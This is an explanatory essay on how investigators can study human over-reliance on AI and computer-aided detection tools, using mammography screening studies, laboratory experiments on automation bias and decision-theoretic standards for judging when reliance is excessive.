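By another measure, the AI helped. The average gap between the specialists' estimates and the true figure fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they could take their time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. An aid can make estimates more accurate on average while moving some across a threshold that affects treatment.

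Rosbach and colleagues describe the overturned judgements as errors "unlikely to occur without system input". Their experiment can't establish that, because nobody judged the images a second time without the AI. A specialist who estimates 28% one week may well estimate 23% a fortnight later without AI input. Some of the 38 losses and some of the 29 gains may be variation of this kind. Every participant also judged the images without the AI first, so practice could account for part of the improvement.

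A shorter gap between the unaided and aided answers leaves less room for chance to affect the comparison. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Of 736 answers, 498 stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, so their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

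Those 23 reversals are 3% of all decisions, but wrong advice could only do damage in the 48 decisions where the physician started out right and the model was wrong. The physicians abandoned the right answer in 17 of those, or 35%. The other six reversals must have happened when the model was right, so wrong advice can't explain them. The 7% in the pathology experiment is a share of all decisions, and the equivalent figure here is 17 out of 736, or about 2%. Comparing the 7% with the 35% would wrongly suggest that the effect was larger here than in the pathology experiment.

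Asking people whether an AI system influenced them is no substitute for recording their first answer. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a 2026 study of 185 medical students, accuracy improved for 65 students after they used AI and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They apparently noticed that the AI had changed their answers, but not whether it had improved them.

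### Deliberately wrong advice

Experimenters can also control the advice itself. Qazi, Ali and colleagues planned a randomised trial in *Trust or Verify?* (2025) and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the recommendations were error-free. For the other half, they contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations.

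Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if those errors did not affect the doctors' work on the other cases, the effect where errors occurred may have been about twice as large.

The doctors were allocated at random, so the flawed advice probably caused the gap. But both groups had AI, so the trial compares flawed advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. If doctors working alone would have scored 73%, the flawed advice did no harm overall and the whole gap is help that the group given it missed, whereas if they would have scored 85%, the whole gap is harm. The researchers conclude that the errors worsened performance "by inducing automation bias", which is a stronger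 claim than either possibility would support.

The same limit applies to an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Each drop combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

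Measuring harm alone requires a baseline without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline. This is better evidence that people using a faulty aid can do worse than people with no aid. It doesn't show the balance of help and harm in ordinary use, which depends on how often the aid is wrong.

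A trial that gives the aid to some people and not to others does measure that balance, at least for its own cases. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians to work with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians who had the model evidently didn't use much of what it offered, but the two-point difference could still combine some answers that the model improved with others that it made worse, as in the mammography trial.

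### What each design can show

| Comparison | Example | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people decide the same cases with and without the aid, not allocated at random | Alberdi and colleagues, 2004 | Net harm on cases where the aid fails | Whether one group was better to begin with |
| The same people decide the same cases both ways, in random order | The trial that Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed | Net effect for each type of person and case | Which changed decisions are chance |
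| People decide alone, then with the aid two weeks later | Rosbach and colleagues | Right judgements lost and wrong ones corrected | Which changes would have happened anyway |
| People decide alone, then see the advice at once | Chanda and colleagues | How often people give up a right answer for wrong advice | Whether they would act the same without first committing to an answer |
| People receive right or partly wrong advice at random | Qazi and colleagues | The cost of wrong advice compared with right advice | Whether they would have done better with no aid |
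| People work with or without the aid at random | Goh and colleagues | The overall effect of having the aid | How much help and harm cancel out |

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis are also limited by their use of fixed written cases, whereas a doctor in a consultation is still gathering information when the advice arrives.

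An investigator with a single missed cancer can use a small version of these designs. Several readers who don't know the outcome could read the film, mixed in with ordinary films, without prompts. If nearly all miss the cancer, the tool probably made little difference. If nearly all find it, something went wrong in the original reading, but the tool is only one possible cause. The reader in the invented record, for example, was on case 61 of 80 and had just taken a telephone call. A second group, reading the same film with the prompts but without the call, would help to separate the effect of the prompts from that of the call.

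## Finding the mechanism behind the error

Even a well-designed comparison shows only that an aid increased the number of missed targets, not how. The readers may have searched the films less thoroughly, or searched just as thoroughly but judged faint signs differently. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) drew a diagram of the possible ways an operator could come to miss more targets with an alerting tool than without it. It connects more than 20 factors to that outcome, including time pressure, trust and the number of false prompts. An arrow between two factors means that a change in one raises or lowers the other. Where several arrows lead to the same factor, any one of them can be enough to change it, so two misses that look alike in the records may have different causes.

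Alberdi and colleagues based the diagram on earlier research and on their own studies of breast screening. They call its three main links conjectures and say it is probably incomplete. An investigator can use it as a list of possible causes to check, but it covers only omission errors and does not show how common each cause is.

### Three immediate routes to a miss

To recall a woman with cancer, a reader has to examine the right part of the film, notice the cue there and judge it suspicious enough to act on. The route to error that Alberdi and colleagues call "reduced search" affects the first step. The reader stops before looking at everything the decision requires and so may never see the cancer, in which case diagnostic skill doesn't help.

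"Explicit diagnostic misuse" affects the reader's judgement. It means treating the prompts as evidence in the decision, although the designers meant them only to direct attention. For example, a reader who has decided to recall a woman might drop the recall because the tool left the spot unmarked. The tool's label warned users not to do this, but some did. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, describe fieldwork in which Hartswood and colleagues watched readers use the prompts as evidence. One reader, looking at an unclear area in dense breast tissue, said that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but that with it she or he would probably recall the woman. Other readers took the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall.

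A "raised diagnostic threshold" also affects the judgement, but earlier and less visibly. Suppose a reader working alone sees a moderately suspicious spot and recalls the woman to be safe. With the tool, the same reader knows the prompts are still to come and provisionally decides against a recall. No prompt appears, so the decision stands. The reader has followed the procedure, which only forbids changing a recall to no recall, but the woman misses further tests she would have had without the tool.

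Readers may also raise their threshold because recalls are limited. A useful tool adds both true and false recalls, and readers can compensate by requiring stronger signs before they recall a woman when the tool gives no prompt. They may then miss fewer cancers overall but miss some they would have caught without the tool. Alberdi and colleagues note that readers may raise their threshold unintentionally.

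### What leads operators onto these routes

One cause of reduced search is lack of time. Designers want a sensitive tool, but a more sensitive tool usually produces more false prompts. The tool in the British trial averaged 2.06 prompts per case in an earlier study. Readers don't just ignore the false ones, because they want to work out why each prompt is there. Pilots have even less choice, because they are instructed to treat every message from the aircraft's collision avoidance system as genuine and urgent. Operators who spend time and attention on prompts have less left for the rest of the search, so they search less for a reason that has nothing to do with following the aid's advice.

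Bin Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of prompt quality by varying the prompts. According to Alberdi and colleagues, seven radiologists read digitised mammograms without prompts and with four combinations of missed cancers and false prompts. The radiologists missed more cancers in unmarked areas when the prompts were less sensitive and less specific. That fits the idea that false prompts draw attention away from the rest of the film, but it doesn't rule out other explanations, because the experimenters measured which cancers the radiologists reported and not why they didn't report the others.

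False prompts can also make a true one less convincing. In the earlier example, the reader dismissed a correct prompt that appeared among several obviously false ones. The reader examined the right place and had the right advice, but had stopped believing the prompts on that film.

When a tool is highly sensitive, operators learn from experience that no prompt usually means no target. Alberdi and colleagues call acting on this "normative reliance", because it is in principle a rational way to make decisions. Operators who do this may search unmarked films for less time or need stronger evidence before acting on them. Greater skill doesn't necessarily protect people. In an experiment with spelling and grammar checkers by Galletta and colleagues, people with better verbal skills were more likely than others to suffer from errors that the software failed to flag. Their performance had further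 to fall, since they could have found more of those errors themselves.

Complacency appears in the diagram as "abdicating responsibility to tool". Operators weigh their trust in the tool against their trust in their own ability, and hand the task over if the tool seems better at it. This trust is a feeling, and may be much stronger or weaker than experience warrants. But people can also hand over responsibility without trusting the tool. Alberdi and colleagues compare this with social loafing, the tendency of people in a group to make less effort because others share the work. Merely knowing that a computer is also checking the film may lead an operator to make less effort.

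People may also rely on an aid without trusting it because they are uncertain. A reader who can't decide about an ambiguous spot, and has no better source to consult, may fall back on whatever information is available. Alberdi and colleagues found evidence of this with cancers that were difficult to detect. Wickens and Dixon, who study how people use imperfect warning systems, raise the possibility that operators with a heavy workload depend on an aid they know is unreliable, to save their attention for other tasks.

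Only one of these causes requires the operator to trust the aid. Finding that the operator trusted it is therefore not enough to show that trust led to the error, and the aid may have contributed even if the operator distrusted it.

### Evidence that separates the mechanisms

Each mechanism should leave different traces. The table lists what an investigator could look for, using the breast-screening tool as the main example. A single case will rarely supply all of this evidence, and some of it requires comparing many cases.

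| Mechanism | Does it require trust in the aid? | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False prompts use up time and attention | No | Search of unmarked areas gets shorter as prompts or workload increase; the operator also misses some correctly prompted targets | Misses are just as common in quiet sessions with few prompts |
| The operator discounts a true prompt among false ones | No | Gaze rested on the marked target and the operator dismissed it; other prompts on the case were obviously false | The target had no prompt, or had the only one |
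| The operator has learned that no prompt usually means no target, and searches less | No, only experience with the aid | Search is shorter on unmarked cases even when there is plenty of time | Search is equally thorough on marked and unmarked cases |
| The operator uses a missing prompt as a diagnosis | No; uncertainty may be enough | The log shows a decision to act before the output appeared and no action afterwards | The decision was the same before and after |
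| The operator has raised the threshold for acting without a prompt | No | The operator noticed the cue and decided against action before the output, but acts on similar cues when there is no aid | The operator also lets similar cues pass without an aid |
| The operator hands over responsibility out of trust | Yes | The operator rates the aid above his or her own ability and checks little even when there is time | Stated trust is low, or the search was thorough |
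| The operator makes less effort because an aid is present | No | Checking decreases whenever the aid is on, regardless of stated trust | Checking is just as thorough with the aid as without it |
| The operator is uncertain and has no better source | No | The aid influences ambiguous cases, and influences them less when other information is available | Clear cases are affected just as much |

Gaze records are especially useful because they help separate failures of search from failures of judgement, but a person can look straight at something without registering it. Where an operator has to open a page or menu to see information, click records give similar evidence and are easier to collect. They show that the information was on the screen, but not that anyone read it.

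An investigator can use a log of provisional decisions to detect explicit diagnostic misuse but not a raised threshold, because a reader who is waiting for the prompts will log "no recall" both before and after seeing them. To detect a raised threshold, the investigator needs the same reader's decisions on similar spots in sessions without the tool.

If an operator missed a target that the aid had clearly marked, a missing prompt can't have caused the error. The operator may have been overloaded, discounted the prompt or erred for a reason unrelated to the aid. Workload records are most useful for comparing cases within a session. If a reader spends less time searching unmarked films only on busy afternoons, lack of time is a better explanation than a settled belief that such films are clear.

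Stated trust is the weakest of these kinds of evidence on its own. Skitka's students made omission errors even though they underestimated the monitor. Some readers in the breast-screening studies who said they mistrusted the tool seem to have done worse with it. A trust questionnaire may predict how often people use an aid in general, as several studies have found, without explaining what happened in a particular case.

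The British trial had no gaze records, but the readers' paper reports provide some evidence. Correct prompts made readers more likely to examine a cancer, as intended. They also made readers more suspicious of spots that they considered even without the tool. A prompt that only directed attention would have the first effect but not the second, so Alberdi and colleagues conclude that readers were using prompts to help make the diagnosis.

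The reports are less helpful for cancers the tool left unmarked, because a reader who leaves a spot out of the report may have missed it or may have seen it and thought it too trivial to mention.

Recalls of healthy women are another clue to the mechanism, because readers who demand stronger signs before acting should recall fewer healthy women as well as fewer women with cancer. The 2004 comparison shows this pattern, and Taplin and colleagues also found that 19 radiologists recalled fewer healthy women when they used a tool. But Fenton and colleagues, who reviewed four years of decisions for more than 200,000 women at 43 centres, found more recalls and biopsies with computer-aided detection and no matching rise in cancers found. False prompts probably led some of those readers to recall more women. Readers' threshold for recall can therefore move either way, and investigators have to measure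 it in the clinic where the error occurred. Alberdi and colleagues say that research had not settled which mechanism was the main one in screening.

### Laboratory studies of attention and checking

Laboratory tasks make it easier to see what people checked, because experimenters decide where each piece of information appears and what it contains. In a student experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick always displayed the correct information on a gauge or map. They attributed the errors, especially the omissions, to complacency or reduced vigilance. Reduced checking is a plausible explanation, since a student who read the right gauge would have known what to do, but the error counts don't show whether a student ignored the gauge or looked at it and failed to take in the reading.

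Reduced checking is a less obvious explanation in mammography because, as Alberdi and colleagues point out, readers have no instrument that is always right. A reader who gives weight to a missing prompt may have looked carefully at the film and still been unsure how to interpret it.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review explains the errors in terms of attention. Operators with several tasks tend to shift their attention away from the one the automation seems to be handling. If nothing goes wrong, they have no reason to shift it back, and over time they may check even less. In this account, complacency and automation bias overlap because both can begin with too little attention to the raw information. Both affect experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't remove them.

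The review draws on experiments that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. They were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. Competition for attention explains why they did so well without the other tasks, whereas a general feeling of contentment with the system wouldn't. This explanation leaves open whether moving attention to the other tasks was a mistake.

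Manzey and his colleagues studied checking more directly, in a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When a fault occurred, an aid proposed a diagnosis, and participants could verify it by opening displays of the system's readings. The experimenters knew which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, so, at least for that task, they could define insufficient checking as failing to open all of them.

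In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found that some participants followed a wrong diagnosis after an incomplete check, while others followed it even though they had opened all the necessary readings, including the information that contradicted it. The researchers distinguish two ways the second error can happen. A person may understand the contradiction but discount it, perhaps by deciding that the reading is unimportant. Or the person may look at the reading without really processing it, which the researchers compare to "looking but not seeing".

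The officers of the Royal Majesty may have had the same trouble when they copied positions from the GPS receiver every hour and didn't take in the letters beside the figures. A click record would have shown that they made every check. These findings also complicate the idea of reduced search in the 2009 diagram, because an operator can complete the search, as far as any instrument can measure, and still not absorb what was there. Asking the operator straight afterwards what the display had shown would help to separate discounting from inattention, although people may fill gaps in their memory with what they expected to see.

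### Counting the same evidence twice

Researchers at MIT and Northwestern University have proposed "correlation neglect" as a mechanism that doesn't depend on poor checking. It means treating two pieces of information as independent when they partly rest on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who doesn't realise that an AI recommendation already takes account of certain test results, and counts those results again. Agreement can mislead for the same reason, because a person who reaches the same wrong conclusion as the AI from shared information may take the AI's answer as independent confirmation. Bennouna compared this to an echo chamber, according to Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026).

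An invented example shows how double-counting can reverse a correct decision. A reader is studying a spot that is initially as likely to be cancer as to be harmless. Its smooth outline is four times as likely if it is harmless, but its growth since the previous film is six times as likely if it is cancer. Together, these findings give odds of 6 to 4 in favour of cancer, a probability of 60%.

The AI has only the current film. It reports odds of 4 to 1 that the spot is harmless, based on the same smooth outline. The reader has already taken the outline into account, so the report adds nothing and the probability of cancer should stay at 60%. If the reader treats the report as new evidence, the outline counts twice, the odds of cancer become 6 to 16, and the probability falls to 27%. The reader has looked at everything and hasn't deferred to the AI, yet the growth of the spot, which only the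 reader knew about, has lost its influence.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. They express each side's evidence as a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more likely the evidence is under one answer than under the other. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the odds. A person who ignores the overlap completely decides by the sign of

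ℓ_H + β × ℓ_A

where ℓ_H is the person's evidence, ℓ_A is the AI's, and β is the person's trust in the AI. Trust here means the weight the person gives to the AI's evidence, with 1 as full weight, and not a feeling. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In this model, the AI can make the person less accurate than working alone only if

λ > 1 − β/2

If the person fully trusts the AI, double-counting does harm only when more than half of the AI's evidence duplicates the person's. The AI must also be fairly weak, or its new information will make up for the double-counting. At 90% overlap, harm occurs when the AI's capability (how informative its evidence is) is below 80% of the person's. If the person gives the AI only half weight, harm is possible only when the overlap exceeds 75%. Lower trust can thus protect people who don't notice the overlap, but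 it also makes them lose more of what a strong AI could add.

The model implies only a small average loss when trust is no higher than 1. For example, if a person is right 76% of the time alone and an AI is right 67% of the time, with 90% overlap, the accuracy formula gives 75% for the person with the AI. Even with complete overlap and full trust, the loss is at most about 1.4 percentage points. A much larger drop, such as the one in the 2004 mammography comparison, would need an additional cause, for example giving the AI too much weight. But a small average loss can hide larger effects on particular cases and on how confident people feel.

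Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers recorded an answer and their confidence, saw a response from one of two AI models, and gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Seeing the AI's response raised their average accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%.

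The workers gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of full weight. At that weight, the model predicts that double-counting could make them less accurate than they were alone only if the overlap exceeded about 86%. The estimated overlap was far lower, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the smaller Llama model. It was highest in mathematics, at about 20%. The researchers could reject the idea that workers ignored the overlap completely, but they couldn't estimate how much of it the workers took into account.

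The results are better evidence of underuse. When a worker and GPT-4o disagreed on a question, the worker sided with the AI about 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose the likelier answer, based on the worker's confidence and the AI's record on each question, selected the AI's answer 92% of the time and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. For the Llama model, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers, probably because the workers could read the AI's reasoning and sometimes see that it was poor.

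Double-counting remains a plausible cause of errors when the operator and the aid share much of their information, as may happen when a reader and a screening tool examine the same film. An experimenter could test for it by offering advice from two aids that are equally accurate but differ in how much of the operator's own information they use. Operators who allow for the overlap will give more weight to the aid with more new information, while those who neglect it will weight the two equally, however much they trust AI.

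### Becoming less willing to say "I don't know"

An aid may also affect whether people answer at all. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* reports on experiments by the psychologist Valerio Capraro and colleagues, which had not been peer reviewed. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model got wrong almost every time.

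In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, people answered correctly 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it, yet they were 2.5 times as confident with it. People were still reluctant to decline when the AI's advice appeared automatically. Small payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made people more cautious but didn't eliminate the effect.

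Capraro and colleagues suggest that AI lowers the confidence people need before they answer. They haven't established this, and it can't be the only effect, because people gave fewer right answers with AI. If they had only started guessing on questions they would otherwise have skipped, they would have kept the right answers they already had and perhaps added a few. Some must have accepted the AI's wrong answer to a question they would have got right alone.

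The experiments measure the effect of bad advice on questions selected to produce it, so they don't show how often people lose their doubts in ordinary use. Most systems store only the final choice, but the experiments suggest that an investigator could also record whether the operator was unsure before seeing the output and whether that doubt was still there afterwards.

A screening reader can't answer "I don't know", but recalling a woman for further tests serves some of the same purpose. If a tool makes readers more certain than the mammogram justifies, they may stop recalling women whose mammograms they would once have found unclear. In the records, this would look much like a raised threshold. The readers' confidence would differ, though, because a reader with a raised threshold may clear a woman while still unsure about the spot, but one who has lost the doubt will report being sure.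 Nobody appears to have tested this in screening, and answering the film questions is very different from reading mammograms.

### One missed cancer, three explanations

An investigator can apply this to the invented record, in which the tool marked two spots on the left breast and the reader missed a cancer on the right. The telephone rang during the 50 seconds the films were on the screen.

The reader may have spent most of the 50 seconds assessing the two false prompts on the left and barely looked at the right breast. Or the reader may have noticed the cancer, intended to recall the woman, and changed the decision because the tool had not marked the spot. A third possibility is that the reader noticed the spot but dismissed it immediately, having grown used to acting on borderline spots only when a prompt confirms them. All three explanations fit the record, and in each case the reader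 might sincerely say afterwards, "I didn't think there was anything there."

A gaze record would be the most informative addition. If the reader never looked at the cancer, the search failed, and the two explanations that depend on judgement are wrong. The investigator could then compare this case with others from the same session. A reader who also skimmed unmarked breasts when the films had no prompts and no telephone was ringing was probably treating the absence of a prompt as a sign of safety. A reader who skimmed them only when there were false prompts or an interruption was probably short of time or attention.

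If the reader's eyes rested on the cancer for several seconds, the investigator needs to know what decision was logged before the prompts appeared. If it was "recall", the reader changed a correct decision after seeing the output. If it was "no recall", there are three possible explanations: the tool had raised the reader's threshold for recall, the reader looked at the spot without registering it, or the reader would have dismissed it even without the tool. If readers have to mark every spot they consider, the log will show whether this one registered. If it did, the investigator should look at how the same reader handles similar spots with the tool switched off. A reader who usually recalls those women has probably become stricter because of the tool, while one who usually clears them would probably have missed this cancer without it.

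## Deciding whether "over-reliance" is the right word

Suppose the gaze record and the log show that the reader stopped searching the right breast because the tool had not marked it. The reader then relied on the tool in Meyer's sense. An investigator who calls this over-reliance also claims that the reader relied on the tool more than some standard allowed. An investigator who records over-reliance as the cause of the missed cancer makes a further claim, that it explains the miss, and needs different evidence to support it.

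Many definitions of over-reliance set a vague standard. When Ibrahim and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for over-reliance, they looked for people who relied on AI "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". Two people can read the same incident and disagree about what was adequate. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a common definition under which adopting a system's output counts as over-reliance whenever the output is wrong. This is easier to apply, but the label then depends on how the decision turned out. Someone who always follows an aid that is right 999 times in 1,000 would be over-relying once and not the other 999 times, despite doing the same thing every time.

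### Checking less often than an optimal observer

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor instruments, proposed a stricter test. He and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed signal doesn't show that the operator was complacent. An investigator must show that the operator checked the instrument less often than an optimal observer would, given everything else the observer has to do. Moray later called operators who check at the optimal rate "eutactic" and those who check more often "sceptical".

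Suppose a warning light comes on for ten seconds, and an operator with several other instruments to watch does best overall by looking at it every 20 seconds. The light may come on at any point between two looks, so the operator will see it only half the time, even when following the best schedule available. Looking more often would catch more signals but take time from instruments where a miss might be worse. If half is not good enough, someone has to redesign the light so that it stays on, or give the operator less to do. Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

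According to sampling theory, an operator monitoring a reading that rises and falls smoothly must look at least twice per cycle of its fastest fluctuation. If a gauge's fastest swing up and down takes a minute, the operator must look at least every 30 seconds. This rule does not apply to automation that fails rarely and without warning, because the failures follow no regular cycle. To find the best rate of checking, an analyst needs to know how often the automation fails, how long the operator has to correct a failure, and how much time and attention each look takes.

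Moray's test raises a difficulty for the experiments in which people overlooked more failures when automation was consistently reliable, because those experiments counted detected failures and even an optimal observer would miss some. Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), tried to work out what an optimal observer would do. They modelled a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and scored each way of dividing attention among them. In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was.

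Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently and fell short of the optimum, but their monitoring improved over time. If a run of good experience had made them complacent, their monitoring should have become less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson consider the improvement inconsistent with complacency as the cause. Inefficient monitoring also doesn't by itself show that people looked too seldom, since they may have looked often enough but at the wrong moments.

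### When a reader can reasonably stop searching

A screening reader faces a simpler version of the problem, which is whether a film without prompts is worth a full search. For illustration, suppose that 1% of the women have cancer, that the tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 27%, and that each woman's films either have a prompt or don't. Out of 10,000 women, the results would be:

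| | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | Total | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 90 | 7,227 | 7,317 | 1.23% |
| No prompt | 10 | 2,673 | 2,683 | 0.37% |
| All women | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1.00% |

A prompt hardly changes the probability that a woman has cancer, because the tool also prompts on most healthy women. When the tool gives no prompt, that probability falls by nearly two-thirds.

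Now suppose that a full search costs 1 unit of effort and always finds a cancer if there is one. If a found cancer is worth V units and the chance of cancer is p, the search brings an average benefit of p × V. It is worth doing if

p × V > 1, or p > 1/V

If a found cancer is worth 200 units, the threshold for searching is a 1/200, or 0.5%, chance of cancer. Without a prompt the chance is only 0.37%, so a search would bring an average benefit of 0.75 units, less than the 1 unit needed to justify it, and the reader can reasonably stop. If a found cancer is worth 500 units, the threshold falls to 0.2%, the same search brings an average of 1.86 units, and stopping is a mistake. Searching films without prompts becomes worthwhile at about 268 units. Films with prompts are worth a full search at either value, because their break-even point is only 81 units.

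A reader who always stops when there is no prompt will miss ten cancers among these 10,000 women. None of these misses is over-reliance if a found cancer is worth 200 units, but all ten are if it is worth 500, even though the reader's behaviour and the women's records would be the same in both cases.

The result also depends on how good the tool is. An earlier evaluation of the tool in the British trial found a sensitivity of around 90%, and Alberdi and colleagues report that its specificity ranged from 23% to 41% across the trial's sets of films. Any specificity in that range leads to the same two answers. At a specificity of 80%, as in the first invented example, the chance of cancer without a prompt would be 0.13%, and stopping would be reasonable even at 500 units.

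Sensitivity matters more. The tool missed about 30% of the cancers in the trial. If all of those had been on films without prompts, then at a specificity of 27% the tool would have prompted on 70% of women with cancer and 73% of healthy women. The absence of a prompt would then have been no reassurance, and stopping would be wrong at 200 units too. This calculation probably underestimates the tool, because some of the missed cancers were on films with prompts elsewhere. A panel also judged that earlier readers had missed a third of the trial's cancers, so those may have been harder for software to detect than cancers in ordinary screening.

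Assuming that a full search finds every cancer overstates the benefit of searching. In the 2004 experiment, readers without the tool recalled only 46% of the women whose cancers the tool had left unmarked. If a full search found 46% of such cancers, a found cancer would have to be worth about 583 units to justify the search, and a reader who valued it at 500 could reasonably stop early. A reader who stops early has usually glanced at the film, so continuing helps only by finding cancers that the glance would miss. A longer search may also turn up more harmless spots and lead to needless recalls, which reduce its net benefit.

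The standard should use the probabilities that the operator could have known. Any readers in the 2004 experiment who searched the unmarked films only briefly may have made a sensible decision based on out-of-date experience from the trial. Judging them by the tool's real miss rate would be another form of hindsight bias.

### Whose values set the threshold

We can't calculate whether a found cancer is worth 200 units or 500, and the people involved have reasons to choose different figures. A woman whose film is being read would suffer from a miss and loses almost nothing from a longer search, so she would want a full search whatever the tool shows. But a longer search of her film leaves the reader less time for other women's films. A search of a film with a prompt finds on average 3.3 times as many cancers as a search of one without. If there isn't time to search every film fully, the women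 as a group might therefore prefer that readers give priority to films with prompts, even though each would want a full search of her own.

The employer has a queue of films to get through and a limit on recalls. The reader may have to answer for a slow session the same afternoon, whereas a missed cancer may not come to light for years. If readers follow their own incentives, they will tend to stop searching sooner than their patients would like. The tool's designers also made a value judgement when they chose how many false prompts to accept to avoid a miss. An operator can therefore disagree with an aid even when neither is wrong about the facts.

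An investigator can most fairly judge an individual reader by a standard that the employer set and explained beforehand. Whether that standard protects patients well enough is a separate question for the employer. In the British trial, for example, readers were instructed to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the tool's output, which left them no discretion to stop early. In the worked example, such a rule makes sense only if finding a cancer is worth at least 268 units.

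An employer's schedule can also contradict its own rule. Suppose the rule requires a full search of every film, but the schedule leaves readers time to fully search only the films with prompts. The schedule then implies a lower value for finding a cancer than the rule does. A reader who keeps up with the schedule relies on the tool more than the rule allows, but no more than the employer assumed when setting the schedule. Calling this "over-reliance" would be correct under the written rule, but it would draw attention away from the conflict between the rule and the schedule.

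In a 2012 paper summarised by Aerossurance, the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones suggested replacing "complacency" with two more specific ideas. People may fail to perceive a risk, or they may perceive it correctly and decide to tolerate it. In the worked example, a reader who thinks that one unmarked film in 10,000 shows a woman with cancer has misperceived the risk, which is about one in 270. A reader who knows the true figure and stops anyway is tolerating the risk. Better information may change the first reader's behaviour but won't change the second's, because the second reader disagrees with the employer about how much a missed cancer matters.

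The investigator must fix the values before examining the operator's conduct. Almost any behaviour is optimal under some set of values, so an investigator who chose them to fit what the operator did could excuse anyone. An investigator who wanted to find fault could instead choose values that make every miss over-reliance.

### Relying too much or relying on the wrong advice

Moray's standard is about how often people check. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman developed a standard for how people use advice. They separate two losses that researchers often combine: the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and the loss from failing to tell which recommendations to follow.

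An invented example shows how the separation works. A reader and an AI system disagree about 100 films, and one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 54 of the 60 clear films and 16 of the 40 blurred ones, so always following it would give 70 right decisions. A rational decision-maker who knew these rates would follow the AI on the clear films and the reader on the blurred ones, which would give 54 + 24 = 78.

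| | Follows AI on clear films | Follows AI on blurred films | Total times AI followed | Right decisions on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational decision-maker | 60 | 0 | 60 | 78 |
| Best possible result if following the AI 80 times | 60 | 20 | 80 | 74 |
| Reader A | 52 | 28 | 80 | 66 |
| Reader B | 36 | 24 | 60 | 54 |

Reader A follows the AI 80 times and gets 66 decisions right, 12 fewer than the rational decision-maker's 78. Guo and colleagues would divide up this loss by calculating how many decisions a rational decision-maker could get right if required to follow the AI exactly 80 times, which is 74 here. Relying on the AI too often therefore accounts for 4 of the 12 lost decisions (78 minus 74). The other 8 (74 minus 66) come from following it on the wrong films.

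Reader B follows the AI exactly as often as the rational decision-maker does, so B does not over-rely on it in this sense. But B is no better than chance at choosing which films to follow it on, and gets only 54 right. A manager who looked only at how often people followed the AI would be satisfied with B and worried about A, even though A makes fewer errors.

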